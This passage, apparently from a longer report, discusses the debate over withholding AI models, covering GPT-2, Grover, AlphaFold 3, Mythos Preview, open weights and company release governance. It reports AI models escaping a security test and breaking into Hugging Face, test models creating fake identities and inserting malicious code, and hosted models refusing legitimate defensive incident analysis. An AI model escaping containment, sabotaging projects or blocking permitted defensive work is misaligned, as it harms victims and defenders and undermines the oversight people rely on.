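Zhang distinguished destructive technologies, such as bombs and engineered viruses, from deceptive ones, which work by misleading people. He accepted that society has to restrict access to the most dangerous destructive technologies, but argued that a deceptive technology loses most of its power once people know about it. Stalin could erase his enemies from photographs because few people knew that photographs could be altered. Zhang thought Photoshop had done much less damage because everyone knows what it can do. He expected people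 to become equally sceptical of machine-written text.

Zhang also thought GPT-2 was too incoherent to be directly useful to an abuser. He later corrected part of his evidence because he had linked to the wrong page of samples. The model's raw output was much closer in quality to OpenAI's chosen examples than he had first written.

Zelikman replied that people can cope with doubting pictures because they mostly use them to support something they have written or said, but that doubting everything they read online would do much more harm. He worried most about astroturfing, which means faking public support for a cause. Online comments are short, so GPT-2's trouble with long texts would hardly matter. Fake comments in a US consultation on internet rules had been easy to spot because their wording was almost identical, but GPT-2 could word each one differently. Websites could respond by checking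 every user's identity, but that would end anonymity. Users could instead trust only people they knew, but Zelikman thought this would strengthen echo chambers.

Zhang's argument about awareness supports announcing GPT-2 more than publishing its weights, since OpenAI had already told the public what the model could do when announcing it. Zhang did point out that art and websites built on open models reach people who never read a research blog, but that is a smaller benefit. His argument also gives little support to critics of later restrictions on models that can hack. A working exploit does its damage whether or not the victim has heard of exploits, so Mythos Preview is closer to the technologies Zhang describes as destructive.

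Zhang and Zelikman disagreed less than the titles of their articles suggest. Zhang accepted a short delay for especially dangerous deceptive technologies, and asked OpenAI to commit to a release date if it thought GPT-2 was one of them. Zelikman wanted some non-profit institutions to get the model under contract for specific research. He would also have supported a fixed delay if he had believed that lawmakers and researchers would deal with the consequences in that time. OpenAI shared the model with research partners under a legal agreement, but never set the firm date Zhang had asked for.

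### Results that other scientists cannot check

Zhang also made an argument that did not depend on how dangerous GPT-2 was. He expected people to believe OpenAI's results because of its record, but that record was based on earlier work that others could examine. He wrote that other groups would exaggerate or lie, and that nobody could detect this without seeing their code.

Biologists objected when Nature published the paper on AlphaFold 3 without its code in May 2024. AlphaFold 3 is a Google DeepMind model that predicts how proteins fit together with DNA, RNA and other molecules. Retraction Watch's *Nature earns ire over lack of code availability* (2024) reports that Roland Dunbrack of Fox Chase Cancer Center, who reviewed the paper for the journal, repeatedly asked for the code but did not get it. On 14 May he, Stephanie Wankowicz and other researchers sent Nature a letter protesting the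 missing code and complaining that scientists could not run the program on large numbers of molecules or build on it. More than 1,050 scientists endorsed the letter, according to its final version, *AlphaFold3 Transparency and Reproducibility* (2024).

DeepMind kept AlphaFold 3's code private partly for commercial reasons, as its sister company, Isomorphic Labs, was using the model to look for new drugs. Nature's editor-in-chief, Magdalena Skipper, said the journal considers biosecurity, among other factors, when deciding whether authors must share their code. In an editorial on 22 May, the journal argued that publishing peer-reviewed work from private companies helps to spread and verify knowledge. A commentary from the American Society for Biochemistry and Molecular Biology questioned how anyone could verify research without the tools to do so.

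After the letter collected more than 500 signatures, DeepMind and Isomorphic Labs promised to release the model, including the weights, to academics within six months. The petition did not make the model less dangerous, so the promise suggests that biosecurity was not the main obstacle. DeepMind published the code on 11 November. Goddard (2024), in *AlphaFold 3 source code released today*, told fellow researchers that they could use it only for non-commercial work, and that approval to download the weights took two or three days.

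This arrangement is a form of vetted access, and it answered much of the scientists' complaint. Approved academics could now test the published claims on their own computers. Companies still could not use the model, and the reviewers had already assessed the paper without it. Some scientists did not want to depend on DeepMind's permission. GEN, a biotechnology magazine, reported that Mohammed AlQuraishi's group had begun to rebuild AlphaFold 3 from the paper's outline of the algorithm, partly so that people could train new versions on private data. In October 2025, Science News' *The AI model OpenFold3 takes a crucial step in making protein predictions* covered an open model designed to match AlphaFold 3's abilities.

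A developer can make some results checkable without giving anyone access to the model. For example, programmers can confirm that a software flaw found by Mythos Preview is real without using the model. But they would need to run it themselves to learn how much human help it needed or how many false alarms it raised.

### Defenders who need the model

In *Defending Against Neural Fake News*, Zellers, Holtzman and colleagues (2019) tested how much defenders gain from having an attacker's model. They built Grover, a model that writes a news article to fit a chosen headline, date and publication. Its largest version had 1.5 billion weights, like GPT-2. Readers rated the trustworthiness of articles from propaganda websites at 2.19 out of 3 on average, and Grover's rewrites of them at 2.42.

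The researchers then trained several models, including Grover itself, to distinguish Grover's articles from real news, using 5,000 Grover articles as examples. Grover was right 92% of the time and the best of the other models 73%, compared with 50% for guessing.

The researchers explained that Grover leaves a trace when it writes. To avoid nonsense, it rules out the least likely words at each step, but human writers sometimes use those words. A detector based on the same model can recognise which words are missing. A smaller version of Grover, with 355 million weights, was only about 80% accurate at detecting the largest version's articles. If the researchers had published nothing larger, defenders relying on Grover would have lost about 12 percentage points of accuracy.

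Zellers explained the release in *Why We Released Grover*, an article in The Gradient. The team let anyone download the smaller versions and gave the largest to more than 30 research teams that applied. He argued that an online tool for testing the model without access to its weights would either fail to stop abusers or hinder defenders. By September 2019, other large language models were public, and the team let anyone download the largest Grover too.

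OpenAI's Solaiman and colleagues agreed that publishing models helped defenders, but said it also enabled misuse and that no defence was perfect. Their experiments weakened the case for Grover's approach, because RoBERTa, a model not designed to write text, detected GPT-2's output better than a version of GPT-2 of similar size did. RoBERTa still needed examples of the full model's writing, but OpenAI could provide those without publishing the weights, as it did in May 2019.

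So defenders could work without the model itself, but a fixed set of samples did not meet all their needs. With the weights, they could change the model's settings or train it further, as an abuser might, and check whether their detector still worked.

In July 2026, defenders had trouble even with models they could use, after AI agents broke into Hugging Face, which hosts open-weight models for download. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes how its staff tried to analyse more than 17,000 recorded events with hosted models, whose safeguards blocked the work because the requests contained real attack commands. The staff then ran the open-weight model GLM-5.2 on their own machines and finished in hours what would usually have taken days. Fortune (2026) identifies the models that refused much of the work as Anthropic's Opus and Fable.

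The attackers were OpenAI's own models, which had escaped from a security test. One was an unreleased model more capable than GPT-5.6 Sol. A model withheld from the public can therefore still do harm if its developer fails to contain it during testing.

Hugging Face did not consider the episode an argument against safeguards on hosted models, but it advised defenders to have a suitable model ready before an attack. Anthropic's verification programme now offers one way to prepare, though its two-day target for a decision is too slow for a company that applies during a break-in. Approval also would not solve the problem of privacy. The attackers' records referred to stolen credentials, and Hugging Face could keep these private only because it ran the model itself.

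Most independent security researchers could not use Mythos Preview when Anthropic announced it, and Mosk found that many of them turned to software from companies outside Project Glasswing. Woodward and Rogoyski (2026) object more broadly in *Sovereign by necessity?* that AI helps only the defenders who can get access to the best systems, afford them and run them. An organisation with old equipment and a small budget may face better-equipped attackers without this help.

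Such an organisation still benefits from repairs to shared software, but not if it relies on custom-built software that no Glasswing partner has examined. Independent researchers could help there, but one working alone may need to write an exploit to convince a company that a flaw is serious, and Anthropic allows exploit writing only for approved organisations.

### Who can afford to build a copy?

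Collecting the data for the largest Grover model cost about $10,000, and training it cost $25,000. Zellers argued in The Gradient that a serious propagandist could easily afford this and would probably train a larger model. On this view, withholding Grover would mostly have stopped academics from studying how to defend against it.

Zelikman conceded much of this about GPT-2. He acknowledged that the governments and large companies with the most to gain from it could also build their own, and he correctly predicted that someone would publish a copy within months. He still thought withholding it would give lawmakers some opportunity to respond. He wanted rules on how companies and governments could use text generators, because he did not expect the field to regulate itself.

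Woodward and Rogoyski cite estimates that the cost of training a leading model has grown by a factor of about 2.4 a year since 2016, and that a single training run will cost more than $1 billion by 2027. Withholding a leading model therefore delays far more groups now than it did in 2019. Copying an older model keeps getting cheaper, though, because the computing needed to reach a given level of ability halves roughly every eight months.

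Even a well-funded company cannot always catch up immediately. The British and American governments tested Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 on 41 flaws in a browser component. The most serious possible result was running arbitrary code, which the best closed models achieved on about 20 of the flaws and Kimi K3 on none.

That comparison cannot show what a government may have built in secret. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote on the company's website in July 2026 that the most dangerous model might be one that China trains in secret and gives only to its army and security services. To prevent this, he wanted to stop the sale of powerful chips to China and the large-scale distillation of American models. The critics are right that restricting who may use an American model would not stop the most powerful adversaries from training their own. But publishing the weights would give such a government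 the model for free, so withholding them is still useful while its own models are worse.

Open weights also do not give poor users the same access as rich ones. Moonshot recommends running Kimi K3 on at least 64 AI chips. An independent researcher can download the weights but will usually have to pay a cloud company to run the model.

### A few companies in control

On 24 July 2026, Nvidia, Meta, Microsoft and 22 other organisations issued a joint statement defending open weights in response to reports that the US government might restrict Chinese open-weight models. The version in Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026) has more than 200 signatories.

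The signatories argued that competition keeps the gains from AI "broadly shared rather than concentrated in a few hands". Organisations that run their own models can adapt them, keep their data private and avoid depending on one supplier. The signatories also argued that it is a security risk for most people to rely on a few closed models, because a breach or fault in one can affect a large part of the economy, and outsiders may be unable to detect the fault. They wanted many researchers to be able to inspect models and develop safeguards for them.

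Many of the signatories had a commercial interest in the outcome. Nvidia sells chips to companies that train and run models, and cloud companies rent them computers. But developers of closed models also gain from restrictions on open ones. Two days before the statement, Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026) reported that critics, including the Trump administration adviser David Sacks, saw a risk of regulatory capture, meaning that safety rules could protect the largest companies from competition.

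OpenAI and Google signed the statement within days, although both make much of their money from closed models. Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* (2026) described Anthropic as the only leading AI lab that refused. The statement did not require signatories to publish any models, so a company could sign it and keep its best models closed.

Dominant companies can also use open models to protect their position. In an October 2022 email, Sam Altman told OpenAI's board that he wanted to release a model about as capable as GPT-3 before Stability AI or another competitor did. He wrote that this would help discourage others from releasing similar models and make it "harder for new efforts to get funded" (Willison, 2026). By February 2025, Altman was saying that OpenAI had been "on the wrong side of history" about releasing weights (Willison, 2025).

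Companies also use the word "open" to mean different things. *Open for Business* (2023) found that the term often reflected aspiration or marketing more than a technical description. Nature's *AlphaFold3 is now open source* used it for a program that companies could not use commercially. A model that outsiders can download but not freely use does little to spread power. These problems justify examining each release closely, but they do not show that keeping models closed would spread power any better.

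### Weights that nobody can recall

In a reply on Anthropic's website, Amodei accepted much of the joint statement's economic argument. He agreed that open weights widen access, give customers more control and increase competition, at least for some uses. He called open-weight models without dangerous abilities a public good and denied that Anthropic had ever asked for a ban on open weights. But he doubted that broad access would help defenders more than attackers, and he stressed that nobody can withdraw weights once they are released.

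Anthropic could disable Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for every user in June 2026 only because it hosted them. The joint statement conceded that developers lose control of published weights and that modified copies are hard to trace.

Nvidia answered that open models can be misused but "those risks are not unique to open systems", as quoted in Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026). The break-in at Hugging Face supports this, since OpenAI's models carried it out. However, Nvidia's answer does not address what can be done once a danger is discovered. OpenAI could stop running the models involved in the break-in, but Moonshot has no way to stop other people from running Kimi K3.

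How much this matters depends on how long a published model stays dangerous. A delay before publication, like a head start for defenders, helps more in software security than in biology. Amodei's main example was biology. He feared that a capable model could help someone quickly turn a virus into a weapon with widely available materials. Citing the US programme to develop Covid-19 vaccines, he argued that defending against such a weapon would take years even in the best case.

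Irreversibility alone cannot justify withholding a model, because releasing a harmless model is just as irreversible. Developers also need evidence that the model they withhold is dangerous. Amodei proposed mandatory safety tests before release for all sufficiently capable models, open and closed. He thought the tests should also establish whether open models pose a greater risk and whether developers can reduce it. Supporters of open weights could accept this in principle, since the joint statement also called for rigorous evaluation. They would still have to agree with Anthropic on how dangerous a model must be to justify withholding it.

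The computer scientist Yoav Artzi, in *Open models, narrow interests, hard questions*, called open models a lifeline for academic research, including his own, but he also took the security concerns seriously. He wrote that safeguards on closed models are not foolproof, but that there is still a difference between leaving a pistol on the table and locking it in a cabinet. He also saw some value in having an identifiable company to hold liable when its model breaks into someone's system.

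### What vetted access can settle

Vetted access can largely answer the objection about reproducibility if approved researchers can run the right experiments and publish whatever they find. A copy of the weights serves them better than a hosted model, because no one can repeat the work if the developer changes or retires the hosted version. DeepMind could give academics AlphaFold 3's weights after a short check. Anthropic would take a much greater risk by distributing Mythos's weights, since one leak would let attackers use the model without safeguards.

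Defenders' needs are harder to meet. A developer can approve security teams in advance and relax the safeguards for them, but some teams will have data they cannot send to another company and will still need an open-weight model they can run themselves, even if it is less capable. Well-funded attackers can build or steal a model without applying for access, so vetting helps defenders mainly by letting them use the best model before it becomes public.

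Vetted access does the least to address the concentration of power, because the developer still chooses who gets access. In The Gradient, Zellers acknowledged that his own team's decision had this problem. Checking every applicant for the largest Grover model took a lot of time, and the team had made the rules "in a completely unilateral way". Another group with a more powerful model could have chosen different rules. He suggested that researchers could instead examine a smaller version of a model when its makers submit their paper, and the paper's reviewers could then vote on whether to release the full model.

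## What did ethics critics object to, and how were they answered?

Some critics also worry that a few companies hold too much power, but they don't simply want those companies to publish more. In their 2021 paper *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru and colleagues asked whether language models could be too big. Bender is a linguist at the University of Washington, and Gebru went on to found the Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR), which is independent of the large technology companies.

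Five years later, Bender was still arguing for less AI. In the podcast episode *Hotter Than (AI) Hell* (Bender and Hanna, 2026), she and her co-host Alex Hanna, DAIR's research director, praised people at the University of Colorado for organising against a contract that would give ChatGPT to more than 100,000 students and staff for $2 million a year.

Most ethics critics write about the AI industry as a whole, so their arguments need some adjustment before they apply to a withheld model. Some would like companies to release less. When a company does withhold a model, these critics' objections are mainly about which harms it considered and whom it consulted.

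### Harms that are already happening

In March 2023, the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with AI risk, published an open letter calling for a pause in work on models more powerful than GPT-4. The letter cited the *Stochastic Parrots* paper, whose authors agreed with some of the proposals, such as marking synthetic media, but objected to what they called "fearmongering and AI hype" about imagined digital minds, as quoted in Fox Business' *Tech experts slam letter calling for AI pause that cited their research*.

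DAIR's *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots* attributed the real harms to people and companies already deploying automated systems, and urged regulators to focus on transparency, accountability and exploitative labour practices. Margaret Mitchell, one of the four listed authors, said in Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research*, "Ignoring active harms right now is a privilege that some of us don't have." Hanna and Bender likewise urged regulators, in Scientific American, to look at detrimental effects "here and now". Meredith Whittaker, president of the messaging service Signal, told The Atlantic that a "ghost story" about AI was being used to "hijack attention" from the problem regulation has to solve (quoted on fromjason.xyz).

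Heidy Khlaaf has made a similar criticism of Anthropic. She is chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, a research group that Whittaker co-founded. In a press report that the institute reproduced, she said that since its first safety policy the company had focused too much on possible catastrophes and too little on harm from current systems, such as ordinary chatbot errors. She does take safety seriously, and in November 2026, according to the institute, she distinguished real safety concerns from unsubstantiated claims about extinction.

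For some of these harms, a decision about release comes too late. Bender and Hanna discussed a company that, as it closed down, sold 13 years of work messages, emails and other records as AI training data for hundreds of thousands of dollars. Bender doubted that the employees had known, when they wrote the messages, how they would be used, and she did not think they had really consented. According to the AI Now Institute, Khlaaf has pointed out that developers often scrape training data from the web or buy it from data brokers, and that this data also gives models abilities that help states monitor people. Withholding a finished model may limit the monitoring, but it does not give anyone their data back or improve the conditions of people who worked on the model.

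OpenAI's study of GPT-2 gives a way to test the complaint about attention. The company gave misuse as its reason for withholding the larger versions, but it used some of the delay to study bias. Solaiman and colleagues tried prompts designed to bring out bias in gender, race, religion and language. GPT-2 tended to associate the word "criminal" with men and "God" with Christianity. They found no statistically significant difference between the 774-million-parameter version and the full model on gender, race or religion, but the full model responded more readily to a language other than English in a non-Latin script.

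Worrying about misuse did not stop OpenAI from studying bias, and may even have given it the time to do so. But the critics have a point here, since OpenAI treated only possible misuse as a reason to wait. When it held back the full model between August and November, anyone could already download a version with much the same biases.

Google's reasons for withholding Imagen included both social stereotypes and misuse, so a single decision can address present and future harms. Later restrictions had a narrower basis. Anthropic cited the danger of weapons and hacking to explain its special treatment of Claude Opus 4 and Mythos Preview, and bias was not a comparable reason.

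Present and future harm are also hard to separate in computer security. Criminals were breaking into hospitals and banks long before Mythos Preview, and the flaws it found were already in software in everyday use. The objection is stronger against speculation about digital minds than against Anthropic's reasons for that decision.

### Who decides what counts as dangerous?

Khlaaf and Myers West (2025), in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, argue that AI companies have taken over a judgement that belongs to the public. They draw on Chauncey Starr, a Manhattan Project engineer who later helped found modern risk analysis. Starr held that in a democracy, technical experts should estimate the likelihood and harm of an accident, and society should decide through its institutions how much risk to accept. He saw experts making that decision themselves as a sign of autocracy.

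Experts cannot make that decision by calculation alone, because people disagree about how to count harm. Starr compared one person disabled for a year with 365 people each disabled for a day. The total number of lost days is the same, but someone who cares about how much any one person suffers will think the first case much worse. Starr thought democracies mixed these two ways of counting, while autocratic governments and armies gave more weight to the total.

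A similar choice arises with a model like Mythos Preview. Withholding it does modest harm to a great many programmers and researchers, while releasing it might severely harm a few people, such as patients in a hacked hospital. Testing the model's abilities can't settle how to weigh these harms against each other.

Khlaaf and Myers West wrote about AI in military and other safety-critical systems a year before Anthropic announced Mythos. They objected that companies set safety standards too low in order to speed up the adoption of AI. A company that withholds a model has applied a stricter standard, but the power to decide alone that one model is too dangerous also lets it decide alone that the next is safe enough. Anthropic made both kinds of decision within about two months, judging Mythos Preview too dangerous and then Fable 5 safe enough.

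The developer also defines danger in small ways each time it sets a filter. Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic faced criticism in the week of Fable 5's launch for quietly downgrading certain requests, and that it changed course. At first, Anthropic evidently did not notify users every time it diverted a request. Users who do not know that a company has judged their request dangerous cannot dispute the judgement. A filter can also treat the victim of an attack like an attacker. ORF America's *Why OpenAI's Hugging Face Hack is Part of a Wider Problem* recounts how this happened to Hugging Face.

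Some developers did consult outsiders. Before releasing the full GPT-2, OpenAI talked to security experts, policymakers, companies that disinformation campaigns might target, and activists who worked on online abuse. Anthropic talked to US officials about Mythos Preview, and the UK AI Security Institute tested it. These outsiders gave advice and evidence, but the companies made the release decisions.

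Starr's division of labour is harder to apply to AI than to reactors. For nuclear power he proposed an upper limit of about 100 deaths a year per million people, roughly the risk that people accept in everyday life. Nobody has a comparable figure for Mythos Preview. The British tests measured how often it completed a simulated attack, and there is no agreed way to convert that into an expected number of victims. A legislature could still require further safeguards once a model reaches a certain level of capability, but it would know much less than Starr did when choosing that level.

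### Learning to refuse a release

On 16 June 2025, ten months before the Mythos announcement, researchers associated with the University of California, Berkeley, proposed limits of roughly this kind. In *How to Say No to the Next AI Release*, Newman, Raman and colleagues (2025) argued that society must learn to refuse some releases, and that private companies must not be the only ones to decide what is "safe enough". Unlike Bender or Whittaker, they largely accepted the companies' account of the dangers. Anthropic had just released Claude Opus 4 with stricter safeguards. Google had reported that Gemini 2.5 Pro had passed its early warning threshold for cyberattacks, and that a revision within months might reach the critical level.

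At a 2024 summit in Seoul, leading developers promised to set thresholds for intolerable risk with input from "trusted actors". Newman and colleagues welcomed the resulting frameworks as a first step but said that they differed in scope, often left their reasoning unclear and lacked real outside accountability. The researchers compared AI with food and medicines, whose manufacturers are not allowed to be the sole judges of safety. They wanted governments, universities and civil society to help choose the thresholds, with a margin of safety for uncertainty. Government institutes that already test models would also help to set the thresholds and warn when a model was getting close to one. The researchers would not count industry initiatives as independent if the leading developers provided nearly all their money.

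Their thresholds cover eight kinds of risk, including weapons, cyberattacks and models that act without human control, but also discrimination, toxic output and economic disruption. This is the best answer to the claim that attending to catastrophe must take attention away from present harms, because reviewers could refuse a model on either ground in the same review. Thresholds are easier to design for some of these risks than for others. A reviewer can test whether a model completes an attack, but discrimination is more often a matter of degree and depends on how people use the model, so any cut-off will look more arbitrary.

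None of the well-known cases of withholding tests this proposal, because in each of them the developer itself decided to withhold. Newman and colleagues address the harder situation, where a developer wants to release a model and the public, through some institution, refuses. Even then, the developer would usually be the first to know what the model could do, so outside reviewers would need access before release.

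Some ethics critics would also distrust the result if companies had helped to write the rules. Boyan Milanov, a research scientist at AI Now, describes the industry's calls for regulation as attempts by AI companies to set their own standards, according to a publications list that includes the AI Now Institute's *Jennifer Huddleston and Sarah Myers West on Artificial Intelligence Regulation*. That suspicion is a reasonable warning, but as a general rule it would leave companies no way to support regulation honestly.

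### Nobody asked the people at risk

Amber Scorah and Rebecca Petras run organisations that support whistleblowers in technology companies. Two weeks after the Mythos announcement, they complained in *Anthropic Warned Big Companies About Mythos* (2026) that Anthropic had turned to the world's most powerful companies but not to any labour union, civil-society group or researcher working to hold AI companies to account. They called the warning itself "laudable, and warranted", and thought other developers might simply have released the model.

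Their claim about who was missing is hard to check in full, because Anthropic left more than 40 of the first organisations unnamed. It fairly describes the named partners. The Linux Foundation is a non-profit, but it supports software development and does not represent the people a cyberattack would hurt.

Scorah and Petras anticipate the objection that a computer security problem needs a response from security experts, since a trade union, for example, cannot repair the Linux kernel. They answer that attacks on this scale have social and democratic consequences that the companies are not equipped to judge, and that the same abilities could threaten elections and jobs.

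The reply is convincing on finding and repairing flaws, which takes technical skill. But deciding which systems to protect first partly means judging whose losses matter most, and people who depend on those systems know things that a software company does not. Hospital staff, for instance, know which machines they cannot switch off to install a patch.

Bender and Hanna discussed a case that shows how much this knowledge can matter, though it did not involve a withheld model. An automated alert at a Nevada hospital indicated that an elderly patient might have sepsis, and a senior nurse told a colleague, Adam Hart, to start intravenous fluids. Hart saw that the patient had a dialysis catheter and refused because he feared the fluid would end up in her lungs. A doctor agreed with him. Bender admired his action but objected to a system in which nurses have to fight for the right outcome.

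Anthropic also had a reason to keep the first discussions small. Thousands of flaws were still unfixed, and each additional person who knew about them might leak them. That justifies keeping the flaws secret. It is a weaker reason for excluding outsiders from discussing priorities, which they could have done without seeing any code, and it became weaker still once the company had announced the model publicly.

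Scorah and Petras partly blame their own field, which they describe as fragmented and short of money. Even a willing developer would have struggled to tell which of hundreds of groups could speak for the public. They want funders to pay for joint projects so that the groups can demand a place next time.

### Large American firms first

David Mussington, who helped lead infrastructure security at the US cybersecurity agency CISA until 2024, had a more practical complaint about the same list. In HSToday's *Mythos Exposes a Bigger Problem in Critical Infrastructure Cyber Defense*, he wrote that "Project Glasswing protects the protected". The launch partners were all American and already had strong security teams. The list left out small water utilities, rural electricity cooperatives, regional hospitals and mid-sized manufacturers, which he thought would gain most from better defences.

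Anthropic's defenders can answer that these organisations did not need the model themselves, because they benefit when the makers of shared software fix its flaws before hackers find them. The Center for Internet Security's *What States Need to Know About Mythos* (2026) explains the choice of first users this way. Volunteer maintainers could also apply for access from the start.

This is a good argument for starting with the makers of shared software, but it applies less well to the machines Mussington had in mind. Pumps, valves and turbines often run on specialised controllers, and repairing Linux or a web browser does not fix a flaw in those controllers. Mosk's finding that Glasswing firms disclosed many more flaws does not show whether organisations outside the programme became safer.

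The organisations Mussington worried about mostly lack staff who could run such a model, so he proposed that the federal agencies responsible for each sector bring the model's benefits to them, rather than just giving them logins. He thought there was still time, because leading models completed on average only 1.3 of 7 steps in realistic attacks on industrial systems. But that time was running out quickly. In May, a newer version of Mythos Preview sometimes completed the British institute's industrial simulation.

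Anthropic's expansion in June answered part of the criticism by adding utilities, healthcare organisations and foreign members, but most countries still had no members. Geist (2026), a Canadian law professor, warned in July that being locked out of the most capable models could leave Canada, a rich ally of the United States, in the "second tier of AI". Poorer countries have less money to build an alternative and less influence in Washington or San Francisco.

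OpenAI had noticed a smaller version of this problem in 2019. Solaiman and colleagues wrote that private sharing of models should not excessively harm researchers with little computing power, and that developers should avoid conflicts of interest when sharing models commercially. They did not propose a rule for choosing between a well-equipped partner and one with few resources.

Wider access would not satisfy every ethics critic. In February 2026 Anthropic signed a three-year agreement with Rwanda to bring its AI into the country's health ministry, schools and public services. Hanna saw something "very neo-colonial" in companies looking for new state markets in this way. A country can have cause to object to access on terms that a foreign company controls, but it can still have cause to object to having no access, especially to a tool that finds flaws in software it already uses.

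### Allies with different aims

Ethics critics and open-science critics have often worked together. In 2023 the bias and accountability researchers Deborah Raji, Abeba Birhane and Joy Buolamwini signed Mozilla's *Joint Statement on AI Safety and Openness*, along with Amba Kak of AI Now. Yann LeCun of Meta and Arthur Mensch of Mistral AI, whose companies published model weights, also signed it. The signatories called openness "an antidote, not a poison".

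Both groups want outsiders to be able to check what companies claim, and both fear concentrated power. In its 2025 report *Artificial Power*, the AI Now Institute argued that people should ask whether OpenAI's "unaccountable power" is good for society instead of whether ChatGPT is useful. By 2026 foreign-policy writers had raised the same concern about power, for example in the Stimson Center's *We Can't Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power*.

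The critics disagree when someone wants to stop a system. Newman and colleagues want a public right to refuse, which has little effect once a model's weights are online. For that right to work, open-science critics who want weights published by default would have to accept a delay for the review, and sometimes a refusal.

Mitchell supports both open AI tools and limits on what AI may do on its own. She now works at Hugging Face, which has a commercial interest in open models. With two colleagues she wrote Hugging Face's *AI and the Future of Cybersecurity* (2026), a response to Mythos. It argues that open tools give defenders abilities that a few rich organisations would otherwise keep to themselves. It also warns against AI that works with almost no human control, and recommends agents that may take only certain kinds of action and need a person's approval for some steps. Mitchell and her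 colleagues argue that people can supervise such an agent properly only if they can see how it works.

Open components make it easier for an organisation to build those controls if it wants them. But someone else can take the same components and leave the controls out, and no one can make them ask for approval. Mitchell and her colleagues expect attackers to develop capable models anyway, so they give more weight to the gain for defenders. If they are right about attackers, a critic who wants the public to be able to say no has to accept that some refusals will come too late.

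The two groups also want different things from training data. Scientists who want to reproduce a model need the data itself, or a reconstruction like the Brown students'. People who never agreed to the use of their writing may not want another copy in circulation. As a compromise, OpenAI published a list in 2019 of the 1,000 websites that contributed most to GPT-2's training data. Researchers could see from it that the New York Times, Blogspot and eBay were among the largest sources, but nobody could use it to rebuild the model or have their own writing removed.

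## Can a company judge its own case?

A developer deciding whether its own model is too dangerous to release has money at stake either way. Calling the model dangerous can help sell it, while withholding it costs revenue and lets rivals catch up. Ethics critics wanted people outside the industry to set the thresholds for danger, but companies still mostly apply rules they wrote themselves.

### Reasons to exaggerate and reasons to play down

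A warning about what a model can do also advertises it, because a model that finds flaws in every major operating system is probably very good at programming. After the Mythos announcement, Mint wrote that such claims normally deserve scepticism. Anthropic had built the model and run the tests, and it would benefit if people thought the model was far better than its predecessors. The day before the Mythos announcement, Anthropic had reported annualised revenue of $30 billion, up from $9 billion at the end of 2025.

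Scarcity can also support a high price. Once the free credits ran out, Glasswing partners would pay five times as much for Mythos Preview as for Opus. A company short of computing power could present the shortage as caution. Anthropic said it staged the release of Fable 5 in June because capacity was limited. It is reasonable to suspect that capacity also influenced the April decision about Mythos Preview, but the June shortage does not show that it did.

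Sales and competition, however, push companies toward release. A researcher quoted by Fortune (2026) said that companies keep building out of commercial pressure and fear of "less responsible" competitors. Even when sincere, that fear can be convenient, because a developer that considers itself the careful one can justify almost any release as better than leaving the market to others.

Both companies were also preparing to go public. Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026) described how they had to convince investors that they were growing fast while assuring governments that their models were not too risky. The Next Web's *OpenAI and Anthropic keep warning about AI risks* noted that within a fortnight, both had warned that AI was outpacing regulation, released their most powerful models yet and confidentially filed for an IPO.

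A company can serve both interests by warning about a model and selling a restricted version of it. In September, OpenAI announced that its Astra model had reached the "critical" level for cybersecurity. The company said it would release the model broadly but at first limit the strongest hacking abilities to trusted testers.

### How much of it was hype?

OpenAI did not sell GPT-2, so exaggerating its dangers could only have brought the company attention, recruits and investors. When OpenAI announced the danger, outsiders had little to judge by except the samples it had published. Later studies showed that people could misuse the model, but not that anyone had. The announcement can therefore fairly be criticized as hype, but the case that OpenAI exaggerated for its own gain is weaker, because it published the whole model within nine months and reported findings that made the model look less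 dangerous.

There is much better evidence about Mythos Preview. Mint thought the threat was credible because other companies took part, especially Google, which competes with Anthropic. Their participation supports the claim but doesn't prove it, since the partners got free use of the model and might have joined as a precaution. The British government's tests and the rise in disclosures at the companies with access are stronger evidence. Although the model found little in some projects, these results confirm that it was unusually good at finding and exploiting flaws. They don't show whether Anthropic had to restrict it so tightly.

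Some of the evidence is also too embarrassing to be advertising. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) reports that the UK AI Security Institute recorded 19 unsanctioned actions by Anthropic and OpenAI models during hacking tests, most of them by Mythos 5. The models tried to create fake online identities and insert malicious code into an open-source project.

Jacob Coxon, a researcher who resigned from Anthropic in September, wrote that the warnings were "not a marketing stunt". In Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026), he says that executives and senior researchers sound calmer in the press than in private. Because Coxon had little reason to promote a company he was leaving, his account is good evidence that people at Anthropic believe what they say about the danger, but they could still be wrong about how dangerous a particular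 model is.

### Who decides inside the companies

Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), staff experts write a report on the risks, and colleagues look for weaknesses in it. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of carrying out the policy, then make the final decision on whether the assessment is adequate and whether the company's plans can go ahead. Afterwards they inform the board of directors and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that Anthropic set up to hold it to its public mission.

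The board and the trust must approve the report if Anthropic's case depends heavily on marginal risk, the argument that its models add little to dangers that other developers create anyway. It is sensible to require a second opinion here, because almost any company can make this argument. However, the Responsible Scaling Officer is one of the two people whose decision the board would review, and also makes the judgement calls on how to interpret the policy. The officer may therefore help decide whether the board's review is required.

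The trust can request an outside review of a report, and at least 200 employees see the full text. Staff can report breaches of the policy anonymously. The board can enforce the policy, but after consulting the trust it can also approve changes that relax the rules.

The July 2026 version of the policy has four thresholds. Two concern chemical and biological weapons, one concerns sabotage by AI systems, and one concerns automated research. None is specifically about hacking, which was Anthropic's reason for withholding Mythos Preview, so a decision of that kind depends more on the executives' judgement than on a published threshold.

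OpenAI's rules cover hacking. *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets two levels, "high" and "critical", for abilities in biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. OpenAI must have sufficient safeguards before it releases a model at the high level. A model at the critical level also needs them during development.

OpenAI now requires a safety review before a model moves from research to use by staff, and another before release. *Managing frontier AI risk* (OpenAI, 2026) explains that the company's Safety Advisory Group may review these decisions and that a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board may oversee them. Tweakers' *OpenAI versterkt toezicht met interne commissie die AI-releases kan blokkeren* reports that the committee can delay a release until the model meets safety criteria.

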